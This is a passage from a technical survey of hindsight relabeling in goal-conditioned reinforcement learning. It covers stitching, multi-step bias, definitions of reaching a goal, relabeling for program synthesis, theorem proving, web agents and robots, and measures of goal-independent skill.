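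Russo's analysis also gives a way to check on copying. In any state, three quantities are equal: the relative improvement in the chance of success from changing the policy for one action, a measure of how much the policy changes, and a measure of how much the choice of action affects success. In the two-move example, all three are 0.04. If the actions make little difference, the policy barely changes. With two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of copying raises success from 50% to 50.005%, which closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy. An engineer can compute the change in the policy without running any new attempts, but it doesn't show whether averaging over goals has caused a loss. Detecting that loss requires comparing the new policy with the one that gathered the data, on commanded goals.

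According to Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, the averaging has no effect if attempts at different goals visit different states, and it can help if the goals need similar actions, because it pools evidence about them. It hurts when the agent passes through the same states on the way to different goals but should act differently there. Copying is therefore safest for the parts of a task where the right action doesn't depend on the goal. Eysenbach and colleagues also describe a modified version of the method that, under some assumptions, always improves the policy.

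### Joining parts of different trajectories

Even in a deterministic environment, a policy that copies relabeled trajectories may also fail at "stitching", which means combining parts of different trajectories. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* with a world of five states. Some recorded trajectories go from state 2 to state 3 and others from state 3 to state 4, but none goes from 2 to 4. Q-learning for goal 4 first raises the value of state 3 and then passes that value back to state 2. The copying policy never trains on state 2 with goal 4, so it isn't guaranteed to choose the right action there. Collecting more data from the same policies doesn't help, because none of them goes from 2 to 4.

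Q-learning has this advantage only if it trains on the right goals. In the grid world of crossing paths, relabeling with final states alone left out the pairs it needed. Drawing some goals from other trajectories supplies them.

Ghugare and colleagues found that a popular maze dataset was a poor test of stitching, because most of the start and goal pairs it tested already appeared together in a single trajectory. They recorded new data in which different policies kept to different regions of a maze, then tested journeys between regions. Two copying methods struggled on these journeys. One of them, Decision Transformer, hardly improved with ten times as much data, and adding layers made no difference.

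To fix this, they change the relabeling by finding a recorded state similar to a training example's goal, usually in another trajectory, and replacing the goal with a later state from that trajectory. If the recordings contain a route from 2 to 3 and another from 3 to 4, the agent now also trains on going from 2 to 4. This raised success on five of six maze tasks with numerical states and helped on most tasks with images. The weakness is the measure of similarity, because two points on opposite sides of a wall are close together even though the route between them may be long. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) takes a different approach, in which the supervised policy also maximises an estimate of the probability of reaching the goal.

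More recent experiments suggest that value learning's advantage is smaller than the five-state example implies. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, point out that trajectories rarely cross in large state spaces. An ant on a sheet of paper often crosses its own path, but a fly in a room hardly ever does. To combine two trajectories that never meet, a network has to recognise that they pass through similar states.

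They tested this in a grid world where the agent carries boxes to target squares. In one setting, the agent trained on moving boxes to an adjacent quarter of the board and was then tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite one. A deep Q-network did this almost perfectly with one box but never succeeded with four. It sometimes dropped a box in the final quarter too early, which created an arrangement it had never seen in training. The other methods were Monte Carlo, which means they learn from what followed in the recorded trajectory instead of from the estimated value of the next state. They did much worse on the test than in training, even with one box.

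In another setting, the agent trained on moving two boxes while a third was already in place, and was tested on moving all three. Most methods succeeded, including Monte Carlo ones, and enlarging the value network mattered more than the choice between Monte Carlo and Q-learning. This is compatible with the finding that extra layers failed to help Decision Transformer, because the setups differed. Bortkiewicz and colleagues enlarged networks that estimate values, and their agents gathered their own 500 million transitions, while Decision Transformer copied actions from fixed recordings.

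Testing on held-out pairs of start and goal that never occur in the same trajectory checks for this weakness. A test on randomly chosen pairs can miss it, as happened with the maze recordings.

### Learning from several steps at once

Many algorithms pass successes back faster with a multi-step target, which adds up $n$ recorded rewards before using an estimated value:

$$y^{(n)} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^n \max_b Q(s_{t+n}, b, g).$$

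With $n=1$, this is the usual Q-learning target. With larger $n$, the target also includes the consequences of actions the agent took while pursuing a different goal. In the four-bit attempt that ended at 1010, flipping the first bit was a good start, with a value of −1. A four-step target gives it a value of about −2.94 because it includes the pointless flips that followed, even if the agent already knows the shortcut.

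In *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Chen (2023) distinguish shooting bias, which builds up on the way to the goal, from shifting bias, which occurs at the goal itself. Shifting bias matters when the agent has to stay at the goal. For example, a recorded puck might slide across the goal and keep going. A good policy could have stopped it there, so the value at the goal should be 0, but a multi-step learning target also counts the −1 rewards from after the puck left. This lowers the estimated value at the goal, which in turn lowers the values of all the states that lead there.

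The standard correction reduces the weight of recorded actions that the current policy would be unlikely to take. This can give later steps so little weight that the agent is back to one-step learning. Wu and Chen point out that some of the bias is useful, because a recorded trajectory may contain better actions than the current policy would choose. They therefore train on the upper part of the distribution of targets and use a truncation technique to limit the error at the goal. Their method remained reliable with ten-step targets, while many earlier methods stop at about three steps.

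The tests used only deterministic environments. Where chance affects outcomes, the highest targets may come from the luckiest trajectories, so favouring those targets could make an agent overvalue gambles again.

A simple check is to train with one-step targets and see whether performance improves. Another is to look at the values at the end of successful attempts, when the object is resting on its target. With rewards of −1 and 0, these values should be close to 0.

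### Three meanings of reaching a goal

The puck that slides across its target also raises the question of what counts as success. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, identify three definitions in common use:

- With a *persistent goal*, the agent earns a reward on every step that it spends at the goal, and later rewards count for less. Its score is $(1-\gamma)\sum_{t \geq 1} \gamma^{t-1} P(s_t = g)$.
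- With *exact timing*, only the state at step $K$ matters, and the score is $P(s_K = g)$.
- With an *opportunity window*, the agent has to reach the goal at least once within $K$ steps. If $T$ is the step on which it first arrives, the score is the average of $\gamma^{T-1}$, counting late arrivals as 0.

Suppose a puck crosses the target at step 20 but is elsewhere at step 50. It succeeds if the goal is to reach the target within 50 steps, fails if the goal is to be there at exactly step 50, and earns a little reward under a persistent goal.

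Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that the three definitions can require different behaviour in the same environment. In their proof, which uses another river, the agent can walk to the goal in three steps, jump from where it starts, or walk one step and jump from there. It stays at the goal once it arrives, and it can't reach the goal after a failed jump. Suppose the jump succeeds 10% of the time from the start and 11% of the time from one step further on, $K$ is 2, and the discount is 0.9.

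| Plan | Persistent goal | Exact timing | Opportunity window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at once | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.10** |
| Walk one step, then jump | 0.099 | **0.11** | 0.099 |
| Walk all the way | **0.81** | 0 | 0 |

Each definition favours a different plan, so an agent that learns perfectly under one can still do badly in a test that uses another. This matters for relabeling because its rules are based on different definitions. According to Modirshanechi and colleagues, the *final* strategy fits exact timing if every attempt has the same length, while contrastive reinforcement learning depends on a persistent goal.

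They also show when the difference is harmless. In a deterministic environment, the shortest path is best for both a persistent goal and an opportunity window. If the agent can also wait in any state and gets no extra reward for arriving early, one policy is best for both exact timing and an opportunity window, because the agent can reach the goal as fast as possible and stay there. The proof shows that the definitions can conflict, but not how much the conflict reduces performance on ordinary benchmarks. The choice of definition also affects goal sensitivity, which the same paper introduces as the average loss in performance when the policy gets a random goal.

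Researchers can find such a mismatch by scoring the same saved attempts under all three definitions. If an agent reaches the goal in most attempts but rarely ends there, it may have learned exactly what the training rewarded.

### Goals that never happen by accident

Joining trajectories still requires recordings that cover each part of the route. A robot arm that has only pushed boxes around a table may succeed almost every time on relabeled goals but never put a box on a shelf.

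Lei and colleagues point out that an agent that learns by copying has no action to copy when no recorded trajectory leads from a state to a goal. Their method takes actions that the policy would choose for other goals it has achieved, and encourages the policy to consider them for the commanded goal too. They prove that this covers at least as many actions as copying does, but the guarantee is weak because a policy that gives every action some small probability covers all of them, whether or not they help. The argument for borrowing actions also assumes that all states that satisfy a goal are about equally good starting points for other goals. This may be true when a box is on the table but not when it is jammed in a corner.

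Goal-conditioned supervised learning has a similar limit, since it explores mainly through the randomness of its own policy. Unbiased corrections don't solve the problem either, because they make the agent's estimates more accurate without helping it reach new states. The agent needs different experience, which Andrychowicz and colleagues provided by starting half of the lifting attempts with the box already in the gripper.

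An agent trained on relabeled goals can end up improving only at what it can already do. Average success on relabeled goals doesn't reveal this failure, so it is better to plot the distance between achieved and commanded goals during training. The agent has this problem if that distance stops shrinking while success on relabeled goals keeps rising.

### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
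|---|---|---|
| The agent expects more reward than it gets and prefers risky actions | Hindsight bias | Compare predicted values with actual returns, then vary the amount of chance |
| A copying policy does worse than the policy that gathered its data | Averaging over goals | Test both policies on commanded goals |
| A copying policy barely changes between rounds | Actions have little effect on success | Measure the change in the policy |
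| The agent fails on journeys that span several trajectories | No joining of trajectories | Hold out pairs of start and goal that never occur together |
| Performance falls as updates use more steps | Multi-step bias | Train with one-step targets and inspect the values at the goal |
| The agent reaches goals but fails the test | Different definitions of success | Score the same attempts under all three definitions |
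| Success is high on relabeled goals and zero on commanded ones | Goals out of reach | Plot the distance between achieved and commanded goals |

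## Relabeling for language agents, instructed robots and program search

For the robot arm, the goal is the position of the box, so a fixed map can turn any state into the goal it satisfies, but no such map exists when goals are sentences. A web agent that fails to find a hotel under $100 may have found the cheapest hotel in the city, compared six hotels, or learned which ones allow dogs. Each of these could become a new instruction. With thousands of attempts, language models have to read each record, write an instruction that it satisfies, and check that the two match. Any mistake they miss enters the training data as a success.

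### Programs and proofs, where the label is exact

Program search avoids this problem. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Suppose the rule is to mirror the grid left to right, and a model instead writes a program that mirrors it top to bottom. The program fails, but the same inputs paired with its outputs make a new puzzle that it solves perfectly. Nobody has to judge whether the new label is right, and luck can't mislead the model because the program gives the same outputs every time.

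*CodeIt* (Butt, Manczak and colleagues, 2024) used hindsight relabeling to train a small language model that writes programs in a language designed for grid puzzles. In each round, the model wrote up to 24 programs for each of 400 puzzles. The researchers discarded programs that were invalid or too slow, relabeled the rest with their actual outputs, and trained the model to predict each program from its inputs and outputs. After 100 rounds, the model had solved 59 of the 400 puzzles. A version that kept only programs that solved a real puzzle's examples stopped improving after about 30 rounds and solved 42. When only programs from the latest round were counted, the model trained with relabeling solved 49 puzzles and the other version solved 24.

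Relabeling explains only part of that difference. The full method also replays a program more often if it matches more of the real target outputs, and the version without relabeling doesn't. A version that relabels but replays everything equally solved 58 puzzles in total and 38 in the latest round. Relabeling therefore accounts for 14 of the 25 extra puzzles in the latest round, and the choice of what to replay accounts for the other 11. Butt and colleagues attribute the second effect to forgetting, since without priorities the model gets worse at real puzzles as relabeled ones fill the buffer.

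*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) applies relabeling to ordinary Python programs and larger models. For each of 400 training puzzles, the system writes 3,000 programs and then makes 3,000 attempts at repairing the most promising ones. Relabeling all of them gives 2.4 million training examples, far too many to train on. The researchers kept at most 50 per puzzle, half from the programs that came closest to solving the real puzzle and half from those that did worst, to add variety. After four rounds of training, the models solved 10 to 19% more of the test puzzles than search alone, depending on model size. After further training on the test puzzles without their solutions, the best result was 52%. The system also trains the models on successful repairs, so these gains don't measure the effect of relabeling alone.

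Relabeling works the same way for arithmetic puzzles. A model that has to make 22 from the numbers 3, 5 and 7 may answer 3 × 7 + 5. This is wrong for 22 but correct for 26, and a calculator can supply the new target. However, models often write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning keeps referring to 22, changing the target in the question produces an example whose reasoning doesn't match its goal.

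In theorem proving, a failed search for one proof usually proves other things along the way. *Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay* (2021) brought hindsight relabeling to this field. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes how to extract these other proofs. A forward step in a search derives a new fact from known ones, such as A from "A and B", while a backward step replaces the goal with something that would imply it. The method finds each forward step that completed a proof of some statement, then traces the search back to the most recent backward step, where the goal last changed. The steps in between form a valid proof of that statement.

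Each search yields hundreds of new true statements, and the agent learns from them what a true conjecture looks like. It also invents its own conjectures to practise on. According to *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, relabeling was crucial for the agent to keep proposing harder statements that it could still prove.

A failed proof can do harm if it keeps its original goal. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) tested this in prompts instead of in training. When the prompt mentioned only that an earlier attempt had failed, a Qwen model proved 33 theorems and DeepSeek-Prover proved 35. When it also included the model's own failed proof, Qwen proved 18 and DeepSeek-Prover proved 14. A failed proof of a different theorem did not cause this drop, and with one in the prompt Qwen proved 42 theorems and DeepSeek-Prover proved 33. The models tended to copy their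 own failed proofs, and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 61% of its samples. Most of Qwen's loss came from failed proofs written in an outdated version of the proof language, whose syntax the model copied.

### A pipeline for web agents

A record of web browsing has no interpreter or proof checker to supply its label. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, replaces them with a pipeline of language models. One of its two benchmarks is WebArena, which has 812 tasks on sites for shopping, maps, software projects and so on. The other is ToolBench, where an agent answers requests by calling online services. For WebArena, a deliberately weak model, GPT-3.5-turbo, produced 3,000 failed attempts and 500 successful ones on 612 of the tasks. Ding kept the other 200 tasks for testing. Each failed attempt goes through four stages:

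1. **Sorting.** The pipeline classifies the failure, for example as an incomplete result, a violated constraint or a broken tool. It discards attempts that contain serious errors, such as invented observations, or nothing worth recovering.
2. **Extracting the outcome.** It lists the facts that the agent found and the actions that worked, using only what the record supports.
3. **Writing and checking.** GPT-4o-mini writes a new instruction, which should sound like a real request, ask for nothing the record lacks, and be about as complex as the original. A different model, Qwen2.5-72B, then compares the instruction with the full record. Each model gives a confidence between 0 and 1, and both have to reach a threshold, which worked best at 0.5. The writer gets up to three tries.
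4. **Packaging.** The pipeline turns each accepted pair into training data of two kinds. In one, the agent imitates the recorded actions given the new instruction. In the other, it learns that those actions fit the new instruction better than the original one.

The pipeline accepted 71.5% of the WebArena failures, and processing all 3,000 cost about $3. However, if no instruction passes both models, the algorithm can fall back on one that the writer rated at 80% of the threshold, without the checker's approval.

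The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did on the 200 test tasks after different kinds of training.

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original instructions | 13.9% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
| Relabeling with random instructions | 20.4% |
| Relabeling without the confidence threshold | 22.3% |
| Successes plus a memory of useful workflows | 22.4% |
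| Relabeling, imitation only | 24.0% |
| Full pipeline | 26.5% |

Across four models and both benchmarks, the full pipeline beat training on successes alone by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points, and beat the strongest competing method, the workflow memory, by 3.0 to 6.2 points.

Relabeling with random instructions is meant to show that careless relabeling does harm. It scored 6.1 points below the full pipeline, but 2.6 points above training on successes alone. The agent may learn something about how websites respond from any reasonably competent record, whatever instruction comes with it. Training on failures with their original instructions did much worse, perhaps because it teaches the agent to make a particular mistake whenever it gets the same request.

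The benefit was largest for attempts that stopped too early or violated a constraint, at about 10 points each, and smallest for those where a tool broke, at 2 points. Relabeling also helped on a different kind of task, ToolBench, where a model trained only on WebArena records scored 66.6% with relabeling and 57.1% with successes alone. The relabeled model had several times as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference depends on the quality of the new instructions.

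Ding also repeated the process, using failures from the improved agent. The success rate rose from 26.5% to 27.9% and then 28.2%. As the agent improved, its failures became harder to reuse, and the share that the pipeline could relabel fell from 71.5% to 66.0%.

### Relabeling a robot's failures while it trains

The web agent learned from a fixed collection of old failures. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead relabel a robot's failures during training, to teach it a task it cannot yet do. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It starts from human demonstrations, then improves by trial and error.

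The usual algorithm here is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The robot makes eight attempts at the same instruction, and each attempt $i$ gets a score relative to the group,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R + \delta},$$

where $R_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in attempts with positive scores more likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the robot learns nothing from them.

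The new method applies when a group's average reward is below 0.8. It picks one failed attempt at random and gives a vision-language model the video and a list of the objects in the scene. The model writes a short instruction that matches what the robot did, or outputs "Nothing" if the robot touched nothing. In a second query, the model scores videos of all eight attempts under the new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for uncertain cases. The robot then trains on both the original group and the relabeled one.

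GRPO can compare the eight attempts only if they are all scored on the same instruction. Scoring them all also limits the survivorship bias that made jumping across the river look safe, because attempts that fail at the new instruction are now counted too. Some bias remains because the new instruction is always one that at least one attempt happened to achieve.

The robot chose its actions while following the old instruction, so the update needs a correction. The exact correction divides each action's probability under the new instruction by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios across every step so far. Over a long attempt, the product becomes too small to be useful. Its median was about $2 \times 10^{-12}$, and a sixth of the products were too small for the computer to represent. Xu and colleagues use only the ratio for the current step, whose median was 0.94.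 This introduces some bias but keeps training stable. Relabeling with the exact correction did worse than no relabeling.

The researchers tested the method on 40 simulated tasks that put new instructions in familiar scenes. With relabeling, the robot took 6 training steps to match the performance GRPO plateaued at after about 30, using about a fifth as many attempts. Relabeling also outperformed a version of GRPO that added a reward for partial progress on the original task. On a physical arm, the researchers demonstrated nine tasks and then trained the robot to put a green container in a bowl, which it had never managed. At first it often grabbed a roll of tape whatever the instruction. After 160 attempts, it succeeded 56% of the time with relabeling and 22% without. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the test covered only one task on one robot.

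### Evidence that progress carries over

The clearest evidence of transfer between goals comes from a simulated robot that had to close a microwave. It failed every attempt at first and never learned the task with GRPO alone. When it also trained on attempts relabeled with instructions like "Put the mug inside the microwave" and "Pull the microwave door open", it reached 60% success by training step 60 and eventually 94%. The original task gave almost no reward early on, so the first improvements very likely came from training on other instructions. Xu and colleagues suggest that the robot learned about the microwave, the door and the idea of opening, and could reuse this knowledge when told to close the microwave.

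They also shuffled the new instructions between groups in the relabeled data, keeping the same videos, actions and rewards. Success fell from 94% to zero. Practice at moving around the microwave was therefore not enough, and the robot had to learn which behaviour went with which words. The tasks could still share some goal-independent skill, because training on wrong instructions may teach the robot to do the wrong thing, which could hide any benefit from the practice. Ding's web agent improved on the successes-only version even with random instructions, so the balance between the harm from wrong instructions and the benefit from practice evidently varies.

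Other controls rule out simpler explanations. Rewording the original instruction, rescoring the attempts under the original instruction, and assigning random rewards each improved only slightly on GRPO. Taking more training steps on the same data didn't consistently help and sometimes made the policy worse. Imitating the relabeled attempts, instead of using them for reinforcement learning, worked very badly. On one set of ten tasks, the imitating robot reached 1.5% success by step 20, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for the full method.

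Transfer to tasks in new scenes was less consistent. When Xu and colleagues tested trained policies on eight instructions from a different set, relabeling did better than GRPO on five, equally well on two and worse on one.

### Running the agent again on the new task

A more cautious way to use a rewritten instruction is to have the agent attempt it. Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) do this in *Improving Language Agents through BREW* to build a library of written advice for agents that operate computers, serve customers or edit spreadsheets. They don't change the agent's weights. One language model extracts lessons from past attempts, another organises them into documents, and the agent looks up relevant documents when it gets a new task.

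For each failed attempt in a sample, a language model writes a task that the observed behaviour would have solved. The agent then tries this task from scratch and is graded again. About half of the failures turn into successes this way. The grade matters because the library stores a failed attempt as a warning, but similar behaviour in a successful attempt as a recipe. The table compares the best version of the system with and without this step.

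| Benchmark | Without relabeling | With relabeling |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (operating a computer), with the o3 model | 56.8% | 61.7% |
| OSWorld, with GPT-5.2 | 65.8% | 68.3% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 46.8% | 48.5% |

Relabeling also helped in all eight comparisons that used simpler ways of building the library, by 0.7 to 6.3 points. However, building the library with relabeling took about 40% more language model calls, and the agent practised on new tasks. Kirtania and colleagues didn't compare this with putting the same effort into extra attempts at the original tasks. They say that the second attempt may take a different route and reveal something new, so the gain isn't due to changing labels alone.

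### Using the outcome without changing the goal

Hindsight can also help decide which actions deserve credit for a success, without introducing a new goal. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) calls one step of its method hindsight relabeling, but that step changes only the context in which a language model evaluates its past actions. The model calculates how likely it was to take each action, first with the information it had at the time and then with the final outcome added to the prompt. Suppose the probability of clicking on a product rises from 0.2 to 0.4 once the model knows how the shopping trip ended, a ratio of 2. If the average ratio over the whole attempt is 1.6, the click gets a weight of 2/1.6 = 1.25.

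Leaving aside limits on extreme weights and some smoothing, the credit for the action at step $t$ is

$$Q^{H}_t = \rho_t\, \gamma^{T-t} R,$$

where $\rho_t$ is the weight, $T$ is the number of steps and $R$ is the reward for the original task. The method then compares this credit with that of other actions taken from the same state. If $R$ is zero, the credit is zero whatever the weights. A task at which every attempt fails therefore teaches the agent nothing, while the robot method would look for another instruction that one of those attempts satisfied.

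Chakrabarti and Indurthi report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model achieved 79.4% success on WebShop, a simulated online shop, against 73.8% for a similar method without the weights. Using the hindsight probability without dividing by the original one gave 75.8%. On household tasks in a text-based simulation, success was 96.4% against 90.9%. The results for rival methods come from earlier publications, and one other method came within a point on WebShop. These gains may be real, but they come from assigning credit better within a task, so they are not evidence about sharing experience between goals.

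### How written labels go wrong

The most obvious danger is that the vision-language model will describe an achievement that didn't happen. If asked for an accomplishment, it will usually give one, even when the robot only brushed past a cup. Xu and colleagues found that removing the "Nothing" answer, the "unsure" answer or the list of objects made learning less efficient. A model about an eighth of the size preserved most of the benefit, so asking careful questions may matter more than using a very large model.

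For the web agent, Ding had three doctoral students check a sample of the new instructions against the records. When one model both wrote and approved the instructions, 5.9% of the labels on WebArena were wrong. Adding the independent checker reduced this to 2.9%, while a checker from the same family as the model that wrote the instructions gave 4.4%. The 2.9% is based on four errors among 137 accepted instructions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 7%. With no confidence threshold, 15% of the labels were wrong. However, strict filtering also removed many instructions that the students considered valid, 39% of those rejected.

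Even a published example of a good label looks wrong. A user asked which open issues in a software project had gone 30 days without an update. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered for those with recent updates, got 8, and reported "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found." The other three were apparently the stale issues the user wanted. The pipeline treated the request as having no matches and rewrote it as a request to list all open issues with their labels and dates. Both models approved the new label, with confidences of 0.86 and 0.91, because the agent had seen all 11 issues. But its answer mentioned only 8 and listed none of them. An agent that imitates this record learns to give an incomplete answer and to apply a filter that the new request doesn't need.

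A label can also be correct but too easy. In another example, the user wanted a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a vegan menu, open after 9 pm on Sundays. No such restaurant turned up, so the new instruction is to find the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, which drops the conditions that made the request difficult. An agent trained on enough examples like this could become good at searching but no better at handling several constraints at once. Program search has the same weakness, since a program that returns its input unchanged can be relabeled as a correct solution to a trivial puzzle. Prioritizing programs that come close to solving real puzzles helps counter this.

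Finally, the new instructions may differ from what people ask for. In Ding's data, the relabeled goals covered 14 of 18 types of task, compared with 11 for the successful attempts. Ding counts this variety as an advantage, which it is if users want the extra types. The pipeline shows the writer the original request as a guide to style, but the students who checked the labels never saw it. They judged whether the record satisfied the new instruction, not whether anyone would be likely to give that instruction.

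## Measuring how much of a policy's skill is goal-independent

The robot that learned to close a microwave by practising other instructions must have carried some skill over between goals, but its success rate doesn't measure how much. "How much of the skill is goal-independent" can refer to at least five quantities, which can differ widely for the same policy, even in a very simple maze.

### A maze with 16 exits

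An agent has exactly 20 steps to get through a maze, and at each step it chooses one of four actions. For 18 of these steps it is in a corridor, where one action moves it forward and the other three waste the step and make it late. At the other two steps it is at a junction, where each action leads into a different corridor, so the maze has 16 exits. Each exit is equally likely to be the commanded goal. The agent can see where it is, and after training it always reaches the right exit in time.

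Choosing one of four actions takes 2 bits, so the 20 actions in an attempt take 40. The goal determines only the choices at the two junctions, which take 4 bits. In the corridors, the right action depends on the agent's position but not its goal, so the other 36 bits, or 90%, are shared across goals.

| Measure | Procedure | Result in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-blind score | Train or run the policy without the goal and record its success | 1/16, or about 6% |
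| Goal sensitivity | Subtract average success under a randomly drawn goal from average success under the right one | 0.94 |
| Goal information in actions | Compare the action probabilities under the goal with their average over goals | 4 bits out of 40 |
| Distance from a default policy | Train a second policy that cannot see the goal to imitate the first, then compare their action probabilities | 0 bits in a corridor, 2 at a junction |
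| Cost of a new goal | Count the experience needed to learn one more goal and compare it with starting afresh | 8.5 attempts on average, against about a trillion with random actions |

Although 90% of the choices are shared, a policy without the goal fails 15 times out of 16. Random actions would reach the right exit about once in a trillion attempts (one in $4^{20}$). A policy that handles every corridor but guesses at the junctions reaches it one time in 16, and one that also knows the goal always reaches it. Corridor skill therefore multiplies the chance of success by about 69 billion, and knowing the goal multiplies it by another 16. In bits, which count doublings of that chance, the corridors contribute 36 and the goal contributes 4. Goal sensitivity is measured in percentage points of success, nearly all of which come from the last four doublings.

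Both figures are right, but neither is the only correct measure of the shared skill. The figure in percentage points depends on which skill we add last. An agent that knew both turns but acted randomly in the corridors would succeed once in 69 billion attempts, so adding corridor skill would then account for almost all of its success. The figure in bits doesn't depend on the order, but it does depend on how finely we divide the task. If the corridors were twice as long, 95% of the bits would be shared, although the goal would matter as much as before. Similarly, a robot arm that made 50 decisions a second instead of 25 could appear to have more goal-independent skill without behaving any differently.

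### Goal sensitivity

Let $J(g,\pi_{g'})$ be the policy's score on goal $g$ when it receives goal $g'$ as its input. For $N$ equally likely goals, goal sensitivity is

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{g} J(g,\pi_g) \;-\; \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{g}\sum_{g'} J(g,\pi_{g'}).$$

The first term is the policy's ordinary performance. The second is its performance when it is given a randomly drawn goal, which occasionally matches the goal used for scoring. To measure the second term, we run the policy with each goal and score every attempt against all the goals.

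Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that, if every one of $N$ states is an equally likely goal, then average performance $J$ satisfies

$$J = C + \frac{1}{N}$$

for persistent goals and exact timing, two of their three definitions of reaching a goal. With exact timing, the agent is in exactly one state when the time comes. Whatever goal it was pursuing, its chances of being in each of the $N$ states add up to 1, so its average score over all the goals is $1/N$. With a persistent goal, the agent divides its discounted time among the states, and those shares also add up to 1. The same argument works for the 16 exits, because an agent that can handle the corridors always ends at one of them. Its performance is 1, so its sensitivity is 15/16.

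Goal sensitivity measures how much a policy's success depends on receiving the right goal. Because of the theorem, it is a poor measure of shared skill. Under these two definitions, policies with equal performance must have equal sensitivity, even if one memorised a separate route for every goal and another learned a single way of walking that it uses for all of them.

The equation fails for an opportunity window, where the agent only has to reach the goal before a deadline. Suppose ten rooms form a ring, and the agent has ten steps to visit the one it was sent to, with no discount for taking longer. An agent that walks round the ring always succeeds, so its performance is 1 and its sensitivity is 0. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove only that performance here is at least $N/(N-1)$ times sensitivity, and the policy with the highest sensitivity may not be the best one.

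### Goal information in actions

Another approach is to ask how much someone who knows the agent's state could learn about its goal from its next action. The answer is the conditional mutual information

$$I(A;G\mid S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{\pi(a\mid s,g)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\right],$$

where $\pi_0(a|s)$ is the probability of the action averaged over the goals, and the expectation runs over the goals and the steps of the policy's own attempts. In a corridor, the agent moves forward whatever its goal, so the ratio is 1 and the information is zero. At a junction, the agent takes the right turn with probability 1, while the average probability of that turn is 1/4, which gives 2 bits. The average over the whole attempt is 0.2 bits per step.

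Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, used this quantity to train agents that reveal or hide their goals. To estimate it, they drew a goal, ran the policy, and compared its action probabilities at every step with the average over all goals. They weighted each goal by how often it comes up overall, but strictly the weight should be how often the agent is pursuing that goal when it is in that state. Past the first junction, for example, a competent agent is heading for only four of the 16 exits, so the other 12 should have zero weight. The wrong weights can make the estimate too high but not too low.

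Equally successful policies can differ in how much information the agent's final state carries about its goal. Modirshanechi and colleagues give upper and lower limits on this information for a given level of performance. With 16 exits as possible goals, their formulas allow anything from about 1.05 to 3 bits for a policy that succeeds half the time. The policy carries 1.05 bits if each failure ends at a random wrong exit, but 3 bits if the exits form eight pairs and the agent always goes to one fixed exit in the goal's pair, because its destination still shows which pair contains the goal.

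An agent's use of goal information can also show where the goal matters. In *InfoBot*, Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019) define a decision state as a place where the agent departs from its usual behaviour to suit the goal. In a T-shaped maze with a possible goal at each end of the bar, only the junction is a decision state. They penalised agents for using goal information during training, so that the agents relied on habits wherever they could. After practising with only two connected rooms, these agents got through ten small rooms almost every time, while agents from a standard algorithm succeeded less than half the time. Their habits were evidently useful beyond the mazes they trained on.

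### Default policies that cannot see the goal

Averaging over goals is impractical when there are too many to list. Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, instead train a second network, called the default policy, to imitate the agent without seeing its goal. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big( r_t - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid s_t,g)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big]\Big)\right],$$

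where $\pi_0$ is now the default policy and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of the same log ratio as before, taken over the agent's possible actions in one state. A perfect imitator would learn the agent's average behaviour, and the average divergence would equal the goal information. An imperfect one makes the divergence larger, so the measurement is an upper limit.

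In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk to a target that moved whenever the robot reached it. The default policy could sense only the robot's own body. Divergence from the default policy was low while the robot walked between targets, where the goal had little effect on its movements, and rose sharply near each target, where the robot had to stop and turn.

Adding the default policy greatly sped up learning for four-legged and humanoid robots when rewards were sparse. It made little or no difference for a simple jumping ball or when rewards were informative at every step. Galashov and colleagues suggest that simple bodies may have little behaviour for a default policy to capture. Even a default policy that used the same probabilities at every step helped in a set of 30 video-game-like tasks with 648 possible actions. It captured a very basic goal-independent skill, knowing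 which actions are worth trying, by giving about 70% of its probability to moving forward and 10% to moving backward.

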